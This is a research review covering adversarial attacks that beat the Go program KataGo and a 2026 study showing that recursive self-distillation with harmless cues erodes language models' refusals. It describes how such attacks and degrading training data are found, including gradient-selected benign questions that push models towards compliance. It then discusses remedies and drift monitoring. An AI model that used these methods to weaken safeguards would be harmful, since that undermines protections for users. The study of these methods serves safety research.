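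The December 2023 version was also vulnerable to a new kind of attack. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids that capture, and an attacking group that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives the forbidden moves as input, but it lost 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. After the developers added examples to the training data, the same attacker won none of 200 games against the May 2024 version.

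### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each defence works only against known attacks, developers could keep finding attacks and training against them until none are left. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. When the defender's results stopped improving, the researchers froze it and trained the attacker to beat it.

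With 256 visits, the defender soon won more than 95 per cent of games against each attacker it trained on, but it rarely reached 100 per cent, even though the attackers were poor players. The final defender also beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with 26 per cent as much computation as the defender, won up to 90 per cent of games against it. The new attacker still won 59 per cent when the defender used 4,096 visits and 42 per cent when it used 65,536.

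All the attackers in this experiment used rings, varying the size and position of the ring or the shape of the small group inside it. A person who can stop one version can almost certainly stop the others, but the program had to learn each version separately.

Finding the attacks took about 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. This training method made the program safer but slightly worse at ordinary Go, although safety and strength may not conflict in principle. With equal search, the KataGo network that the program started from won 66 per cent of games against the final defender.

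### A different kind of network

Most strong Go programs use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from nearby points. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, explains that researchers suspected this design because a network that works locally may struggle with a ring of stones that covers much of the board.

Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It learned only from its own games and reached roughly the level of a top professional, winning two of three games against professionals. After further training, a cyclic attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. This attack took a lot of compute compared with the defender's training, which had been short. The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5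 per cent of games when the new program used 512 visits.

Pelrine also beat the transformer program, which he found the easiest of the new opponents to attack. Against KataGo's December 2023 version, he needed more than 20 attempts to copy one cyclic attack at 512 visits, but he succeeded with another on his third attempt at 4,096 visits. A skilled person could still exploit the weakness after KataGo had trained on the attack for a year.

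### What extra search can and can't repair

More search made every attack less successful, but by very different amounts.

| Program under attack | Attack | Attacker's wins with less search | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic attack | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic attack trained against it | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
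| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic attack trained against it | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Final defender after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| Final defender after nine rounds | New attacker, trained separately | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

The gift attack also became much less successful above about 1,000 visits. Its consequences appear after a small, fixed number of moves, so a moderately deep search finds them. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come long before the attacker captures the ring. A search that stops before the capture relies on the network's evaluation of the position, and the network rates the ring as safe.

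In one test position, Black was winning on a small 11×11 board that contained a ring of stones. The transformer program gave White an average chance of winning of 80 per cent at 512 search visits, but only 6.5 per cent at 2,048. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the program gave White 1.7 per cent at 512 visits. The program could therefore judge the rest of the position, and a deeper search could correct its mistake about the ring.

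In a full-sized game, the attacker can place the capture so far ahead that this correction takes a great deal of search. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the May 2024 version of KataGo plays above the best human level with only 64 visits. Even with about a thousand times as many visits, it lost most of its games to the cyclic attacker. The defended programs needed more search against the strongest attackers than they would have needed to beat copies of themselves.

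Amplification has the same limit during training. If the network makes the same error in evaluating every line the search explores, the next network learns to repeat that error.

### Why self-play leaves the mistake in place

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training process causes this vulnerability. A program that only plays itself faces an opponent with the same strengths and errors, which may make it less likely to explore unusual positions. If KataGo's network wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, for example, the side that could capture the ring doesn't try, because it uses the same network. The game ends without a capture, so the result doesn't correct the evaluation. The random noise in AlphaGo Zero's move selection might produce the first move of an attack, but a cyclic attack needs many coordinated moves.

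Even if such positions do arise, they are too rare to change the average error much, so a network can become far stronger without correcting this mistake.

Two results fit this explanation. Training on cyclic positions quickly improved KataGo's play in the positions it had seen. Tseng and colleagues also tracked the transformer program and a convolutional one during training and found that both became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they became stronger, so ordinary self-play was not gradually removing the weakness.

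But a lack of such positions can't be the whole cause. The final defender in the nine-round experiment had played many games against cyclic attackers, with correct results for every game, and still failed against new variations. The network also has to generalise to rings it hasn't seen.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says he thinks networks learn rules of thumb from ordinary positions and wrongly apply them to groups that loop back on themselves. His example is a rule for judging eyes. An eye is an empty point enclosed by a group, and a group with two real eyes can't be captured. Players often judge whether an eye is real by counting how many of the four diagonal points around it the opponent controls. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is usually false. This rule works for most groups, but when a group loops back on itself, an eye that looks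 false may be real.

He says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, thanks to examples added by hand. But liberties, eyes and neighbouring groups can combine in too many ways for anyone to provide examples of them all. He thinks the underlying problem is still unsolved, because networks apparently can't learn the idea from a few examples, as people often can.

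### Would other networks or training methods help?

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers with a purely convolutional one, after training both on a million human games. Each network played the original cyclic attacker 720 times, starting from 24 positions in which a ring had already formed. The convolutional network lost 70 per cent of these games and the mixed network lost 24 per cent.

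The convolutional network's result suggests that the weakness can appear without self-play. Vulnerable rings are rare in human games too, so a network trained on those games may also learn rules that fail on rings. The result is only moderate evidence, because starting with a ring on the board made the attacker's task much easier.

The mixed network's better result shows that the design matters to some extent, but not that the network is robust, since Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer program also did well against the original attacker, but then lost most of its games to one trained to beat it.

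Other training methods might expose such weaknesses before an attacker finds them. A program could train against a varied population of opponents, or use methods that have worked in poker and Stratego, which aim for strategies that are hard to exploit. Tseng and colleagues also suggest finding attacks with less computation, perhaps through relaxed adversarial training, so that the defender can learn from many more of them. A program could also keep learning while people use it, so that an attacker no longer faces a fixed target. Tseng and colleagues didn't test any of these methods.

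### Lessons for other loops

Years of self-play in Go did not remove a serious weakness, even though the rules determine exactly who wins. Iterated amplification depends more than Go training does on which questions come up in training, because only the overseer can notice a wrong answer.

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo were trained separately from KataGo but also misjudged rings. So Hubinger's worry about overseers that share the student's flaws may apply to separately trained models of a similar kind as well as to copies of the student.

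The results for Go programs don't establish how often language models have comparable weaknesses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Training their attackers also took a lot of computation and repeated access to a fixed copy of the program. A system that nobody is trying to exploit may run for years without receiving the inputs on which it fails, as KataGo did. But once an attack is known, people may be able to use it without that access or computing power, as Pelrine did.

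KataGo played to win in every game but misjudged which positions were winning, so the attacks are not evidence that training changed its aims. They also can't show whether a training loop would preserve an aim without outside help, because the rules of Go provide that help by rewarding winning in every training game.

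## What happens to safe language models distilled on their own outputs?

Most self-training loops for language models do not reward refusing dangerous requests, so nothing reinforces a model's refusals from one round to the next. A study published in October 2026 tested whether refusals persist under these conditions. Its models initially handled a set of harmful questions safely, then learned only from their own answers and a harmless cue. After training, some complied with more than 90 per cent of the requests on a standard safety test.

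The researchers used self-distillation, which other teams had shown earlier in the year to be an efficient way to make models more capable.

### How self-distillation works

Suppose a family asks for a dinner plan without nuts, the model suggests korma, and the family replies, "We said no nuts." With that reply in its prompt, the same model gives korma a much lower probability. Self-distillation trains the model to give korma that lower probability without the reply in its prompt.

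Write x for the request, f for the extra context (here the family's reply) and y for the answer. At each token t, the student's probabilities are π(·|x, y_<t), where y_<t is the answer so far. The teacher is the same network with f added to its prompt, so its probabilities are π(·|x, f, y_<t). In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes the answer, and the loss is

E_{y ~ π(·|x)} Σ_t KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π(·|x, f, y_<t) )

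In off-policy self-distillation, the teacher writes the answer and the two distributions swap places:

E_{y ~ π(·|x, f)} Σ_t KL( π(·|x, f, y_<t) ‖ π(·|x, y_<t) )

KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible next tokens. It measures how much p differs from q and is zero only when they are the same. Both methods treat the teacher's probabilities as fixed during each update. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by making the teacher ignore f.

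The two losses emphasise different things. Treat each dish as a single token, and suppose the model has three options for Monday.

| Dish | Student's probability | Teacher's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Korma | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Lentil curry | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Tomato soup | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The on-policy divergence is as high as 0.58 because the student often suggests korma and the teacher almost never does. The off-policy divergence is 0.28 and comes from the two dishes the teacher prefers. On-policy training mainly corrects what the student already does, while off-policy training also trains it on answers it would rarely have written itself.

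### What the method gains

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter and colleagues used error messages and failed tests as the extra context. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest questions. Its accuracy rose from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, while training with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses only each attempt's score, raised it to 41.2 per cent. Self-distillation also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. The final evaluation used a fuller set of tests on the same problems, so these figures don't measure performance on new problems.

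They also trained two models to answer science questions and use software tools, and tested them on questions held back from training. The only feedback was whether an answer was right, so they gave the model a successful attempt at the same question as context for failed ones. Self-distillation averaged 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6, and the self-distilled models' answers were on average less than a third as long as those from GRPO.

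*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used expert demonstrations as the context. The researchers taught a 7-billion-parameter model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The model got every detail right on 89 per cent of questions, compared with 80 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on written answers. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98 per cent, compared with 80 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The method took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

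On-policy training mattered in both studies. Shenfeld and colleagues' student did worse when trained on answers the same teacher had written in advance. In Hübotter and colleagues' study, a model trained on the teacher's successful answers scored 42.7 per cent on the programming problems, and its other abilities declined slightly more than with on-policy training.

The method also needs a model that uses its prompt well. In Shenfeld and colleagues' science test, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 7-billion model did 4 points better and a 14-billion model 7 points better. Adding feedback to the teacher's prompt doesn't always help, either. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a test of a 120-billion-parameter model on KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing code for graphics processors. The model scored 26.3 per cent with feedback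 and 30.4 per cent without it. Results varied a lot between runs, but the model scored higher without feedback in all three comparisons.

The choice of weights for the teacher turned out to matter too. Hübotter and colleagues compared four options on the programming problems.

| Teacher's weights | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| The current student's | 36.1% |
| The original model's, frozen | 48.8% |
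| A running average of the student's | 49.3% |
| A blend of the current teacher and the original | 50.6% |

Training eventually diverged when the current student served as its own teacher. A frozen teacher was nearly as good as the best option, even though it couldn't improve as the student did.

### How refusals disappeared

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Federico Di Gennaro and Fanny Yang used the current student as the teacher throughout. They tested two open models with 14 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, on 20 harmful questions that another model wrote about subjects such as weapons, theft, hacking and self-harm. Both models handled all 20 safely before training. Qwen3 declined 19 outright, while Phi-4 more often turned the question into a harmless one, for example by explaining how to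 prevent theft when asked how to steal.

Each round had three steps:

1. The current model answered one of the 20 questions, with the cue in its prompt in off-policy training and without it in on-policy training.
2. The same model, with the cue, supplied the target probabilities for each token of that answer.
3. One training update moved the model without the cue towards those targets, and the updated model became both student and teacher for the next question.

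Two of the three fixed cues, "Excellent" and "I like Owls", have nothing to do with weapons or theft, and adding either to a prompt initially left the models as safe as before or made them refuse more. The third, "Do not help with my request", was a control that should have strengthened refusals.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested the trained models on unseen questions from two benchmarks. SORRY-Bench contains 440 unsafe requests, and a separate model judges whether each answer complies. StrongREJECT contains 313 and scores how harmful each answer is. At the start, Qwen3 already complied with 31 per cent of the SORRY-Bench requests and Phi-4 with 26 per cent.

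After off-policy training with "Excellent", the compliance rate was 97 per cent for Qwen3 and 94 per cent for Phi-4. Qwen3 took six passes through the 20 questions (120 updates) and Phi-4 took four (80 updates). "I like Owls" raised Phi-4's rate to as much as 89 per cent. On-policy training had a smaller effect. The two models reached 47 to 57 per cent with "Excellent", and Qwen3 reached 73 per cent with "I like Owls". Results on StrongREJECT were similar. With the control cue, harmfulness fell or stayed close to its starting level.

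The on-policy runs also used lower learning rates and many more updates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the answers or establish that on-policy training is safer by a fixed margin. On-policy training might still be expected to have a smaller effect, since off-policy training gives the student direct practice on whatever new answers the cue produces.

Two further tests suggest that the repetition is the cause. Abdel Sadek and colleagues fine-tuned the original models on the safe answers that the first teacher had written with the cue "Excellent", and compliance fell slightly. They also ran off-policy self-distillation with the teacher frozen at its original weights, and compliance did not rise. The 20 questions, the cue and the first answers were therefore not enough to cause the problem, which appeared only when each updated model became the next teacher.

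The trained models kept their scores on school mathematics and instruction following, so a developer who tested only these abilities would have noticed nothing wrong.

### Praise from a simulated user

Fixed cues are artificial, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also had a smaller Qwen3 model play a friendly user. An "engaged" user liked clear explanations, and a "practical" one liked useful advice. The user stated a style preference before the answer in the off-policy version and reacted to the answer in the on-policy version. The researchers instructed both users to accept refusals, and in their first reactions the users praised the model for refusing.

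Qwen3's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31 per cent to as much as 64 per cent off-policy and 55 per cent on-policy. The average StrongREJECT score reached 41 per cent with the engaged user.

The on-policy users had to be positive about everything, so they praised the model's harmful answers too once it started giving them. This makes the setup less realistic than it sounds, because a real user might have objected, although people who ask harmful questions are perhaps the least likely to do so. The result is a good reason not to treat friendly feedback as a safety check, but it is weaker evidence about feedback from people who notice a bad answer and complain.

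### Harmless questions

The 20 training questions didn't all have to be harmful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced some of them with harmless ones, such as how many days a leap year has, and repeated the training with "Excellent".

| Harmful questions out of 20 | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 31% | 26% | 26% |
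| 15 | 88% | 49% | 99% | 79% |
| 10 | 84% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 | 72% | 14% | 90% | 75% |

The figures are compliance rates on SORRY-Bench, each from a single trained model. With five harmful questions, off-policy training still made both models comply with most requests, while on-policy training made Qwen3 safer than before. Phi-4's on-policy compliance rates were all higher with five harmful questions than with 20, so the effect doesn't simply grow with the share of harmful questions.

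In preliminary tests, training on randomly generated harmless questions alone did not cause misalignment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore searched for harmless questions that would. They took a set of harmful requests, each with an unsafe answer from one of their misaligned models and a safe answer from the original. They defined J as the average log probability per token of the unsafe answers minus that of the safe ones, so J rises as the model comes to favour unsafe answers. Each harmless question then got the score

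s = ∇J · Δθ

where Δθ is the change in the weights from one self-distillation update on that question. A high score predicts that the update will make unsafe answers relatively more likely. They trained the model on the highest-scoring questions, and repeated the selection as the model changed.

This raised Qwen3's compliance to 53 per cent on-policy and 83 per cent off-policy. Phi-4 reached 70 per cent either way. The effects on StrongREJECT were smaller, with scores of no more than 24 per cent, and Qwen3's on-policy result was not statistically significant.

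The selection method used harmful answers to find the questions, but the model never trained on those answers. The result is therefore evidence that checking each training question's content doesn't guarantee safety, but not that ordinary data would often have this effect, because a developer without such a method would have to find the right questions by accident.

However, one result makes ordinary data look less safe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether the scores could work as a filter by training each model for 200 updates on the 20 harmless questions with the lowest scores, which were predicted to be the safest. Qwen3's compliance fell to 28 per cent off-policy and 23 per cent on-policy, but Phi-4's rose from 26 per cent to 55 per cent off-policy and 47 per cent on-policy. The reassuring result for random questions may therefore not hold for every model or for longer training.

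### Larger models changed more

Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the off-policy experiment with "Excellent" on Qwen3 models of six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest became slightly safer. Misalignment increased more in larger models, rising by 64 points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT in the largest. The 14-billion-parameter model's SORRY-Bench score had already risen by 66 points in the main experiment, which left little room for a larger model to do worse on that test.

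Larger models respond more strongly to their prompts, which would make each round's shift bigger. This is also why larger models learn more from self-distillation. If this explanation is right, the models that gain most from the method are also the most exposed to this failure. Smaller models also started out more compliant, so they had less safety to lose.

### How a small shift could grow

The researchers' hypothesis is that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the next tokens, that training builds this change into the model, and that the next round adds another change on top. The following toy calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose the odds that a model complies with a certain harmful request are 1 to 1,000, the cue multiplies those odds by 1.5, and each student matches its teacher exactly. After n rounds the odds are

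1.5ⁿ / 1,000

| Rounds | Probability of complying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 15 | 30% |
| 17 | 50% |
| 20 | 77% |
| 25 | 96% |

The model's behavior barely seems to change in the first few rounds. After 17 rounds it is about as likely to comply as to refuse, and a few rounds later it nearly always complies. If the teacher were frozen, every round would have the same target odds of compliance, 1.5 to 1,000, and the probability would stay at 0.15 per cent. A cue that lowered the odds, as the control cue presumably does, would make the model more likely to refuse with each round.

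The measurements partly fit this picture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the original Qwen3 with its successors at each position in their answers. The difference grew during training and was concentrated in the first few tokens. Earlier research found that safety training mostly affects these opening tokens. A model that no longer begins with "I'm sorry" may go on to answer the question, because little in its later training stops it.

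The toy calculation doesn't fully explain the results for "Excellent" and "I like Owls", which didn't make the original models more compliant when the researchers put them in the prompt. If these cues kept multiplying the odds of compliance by the same factor as at the start, that factor would be about 1 or less, and compliance wouldn't grow. The cues may have shifted the models towards different opening words that became dangerous only after several rounds, or their effects may have changed as the models changed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present their explanation as an initial hypothesis, and they don't know which properties make a cue harmful.

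Subliminal learning in the form Cloud and colleagues studied can't explain the result, because their teachers had the unwanted trait before training began, whereas here the trait developed during the loop.

### How much weight the study can bear

Training for long enough made the models produce nonsense or repeat the cue, a form of model collapse. The researchers discarded any model that gave broken answers more than 5 per cent of the time. From the rest, they reported the model from the training pass with the highest combined misalignment on a sample of the two tests, so the headline figures are peaks. A developer who stopped at another point would probably have got a safer model, but would not have known which point was safe without testing refusals.

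The study covers two model families and no model larger than 32 billion parameters, which is far smaller than today's leading systems. The models trained on very few questions and, in the main experiments, had no useful task to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether safety would also erode during self-distillation on programming problems, which is much closer to what developers want to do. As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or a reply.

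The extra context also didn't give the teacher more time to think. "Excellent" is one word, and it contains no information that helps answer the question. The experiment tests what happens when a model repeatedly learns from a slightly altered version of itself. It doesn't test Christiano's claim that a model keeps its aims when it deliberates for longer, or whether written reasoning makes a model behave more safely.

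The study bears on the inductive argument for iterated amplification. If each round preserves alignment only approximately, the argument depends on something stopping small losses from adding up. Christiano argued that a corrigible system would correct them. The study doesn't refute him, because its models had no overseer to help with correction and nobody had trained them to be corrigible. It does show that good behaviour at the start and a nearly harmless first step are not enough to prevent this build-up.

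### Keeping the teacher close to the original

Freezing the teacher is the simplest remedy, and it worked in the one case that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested. On Hübotter and colleagues' programming problems, it was only about 2 points less accurate than the best alternative. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation methods, describes another method, OPSD, that always keeps the teacher frozen. However, a frozen teacher can't get better each round, and that improvement is what made the loop attractive as a form of amplification.

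A blend of the current and original models is a compromise. In the toy calculation, suppose that before the cue is added, the teacher's log-odds are a weighted average, with weight w on the original model. The odds then stop growing once they have increased by a factor of

1.5^(1/w)

If w is 0.5, the limit is 2.25 times the original odds, or about 0.2 per cent. If w is 0.1, the limit is 58 times, or about 5 per cent. If w is 0.01, the limit is so high that it offers no protection. A weight large enough to keep training stable may therefore be too small to keep the model safe.

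Taking smaller steps slows the change but doesn't limit its total size. *iSDFT* (2026) proposes limiting how far each update moves towards the teacher, which standard self-distillation treats as the complete target. If each student in the toy calculation moved only halfway to its teacher in log-odds, reaching even odds would take 34 rounds instead of 17. A running average of the student's weights would also only delay the change. Neither study of these methods was designed to test refusals, so the real effects could differ.

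Another possible remedy is to leave the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed phrases such as "Based on the text" this way. Their student sometimes began answers with these phrases, which it had learned from a teacher that was given a text the student didn't have. The damage to refusals was also concentrated in the first few tokens, so the same change might slow it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't report trying this, and Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as a workaround.

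Developers could also test for drift directly. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for monitoring and controlling changes in alignment while a system improves itself. The toy calculation suggests that any such monitor should compare each model with the original, not just with its predecessor. In that calculation, the first round adds 0.05 percentage points to the probability of complying, which is too little to detect with a few hundred test questions.

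### Using self-distillation to make models safer

The results with the control cue suggested that the same method can strengthen refusals. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used it for that purpose on reasoning models, whose training in mathematics and code can weaken their refusals. They told a frozen copy of the model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse. The copy wrote its reasoning and answer, and a separate safety model, Llama Guard 3, removed any response it judged unsafe. They then trained the original model to give the remaining responses without the instruction. The training data also included ordinary questions, answered without any instruction, to keep the model helpful.

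For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the share of harmful responses on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, fell from 38 to 10 per cent. Its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 74.5 to 77.2 per cent, and its refusal rate on harmless questions rose only from 0.8 to 2.8 per cent. For an 8-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek family, the share of harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 52 to 27 per cent, with no real change in reasoning.

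Much of the improvement came from the instruction to refuse. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 19.6 per cent before training on a combined measure of harmful answers and needless refusals, where lower is better. It scored 4.5 per cent with the full method, but 21.3 per cent when Lee and colleagues left out the instruction and relied on the filter. Filtering alone kept mostly requests that the model already handled well.

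Lee and colleagues also tried on-policy self-distillation with a fixed teacher on the smallest Qwen3 model. It lowered the combined measure from 48.2 to 28.9 per cent, about as much as their own method did, but took 37 hours of training instead of about three.

These gains may look larger than they are, because Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and judged the harmful requests in the tests. A kind of harm it overlooks could get past both the filter and the tests. The method also assumes that the model can already recognise and refuse harmful requests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiment differed in every respect that seems to matter, with a cue unrelated to safety, no filter, and a teacher that changed with every update.

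Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, took the extra context from real users. They trained on about 14,000 conversations from the existing WildFeedback dataset, using each user reply to a chatbot's answer as f. These replies were often complaints or requests for changes. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, which judges the quality of answers to general requests, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved by 8 points but got slightly worse at hard programming and mathematics questions.

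They call these improvements in alignment, but their tests measured helpfulness, knowledge and obedience to instructions. None of the main benchmarks measured whether the models still refused harmful requests. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer such a system towards unsafe behaviour, and that the method can't tell well-meant signals from hostile ones. In tests with simulated users, within 50 interactions the judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's more than 85 per cent of the time, and the model reversed what it had learned when the user's preferences changed.

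Kleine Buening and colleagues also found that an irrelevant reply, such as a multiplication question after a request for an email, had almost no effect on the target probabilities. This seems to conflict with the damage done by "I like Owls", but they measured the signal from single replies, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated one cue for many rounds. Negligible shifts may add up over a hundred repetitions. Replies in real conversations vary more than a fixed cue, so their small effects might cancel out, but neither team tested this.

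Consistency training, a related family of methods, also gives mixed results. It trains a model to give similar outputs to related inputs, usually without correct answers to learn from. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tried seven such methods on 108 models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, and the outcomes varied widely.

Lee and colleagues ran their method for only one round and suggest repeating it as future work. A developer who did so would have to choose between keeping the original model as the teacher and using each safer student as the next teacher. Using the students as teachers could strengthen refusals further, but it would also reintroduce the recursive step that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found necessary for the damage.
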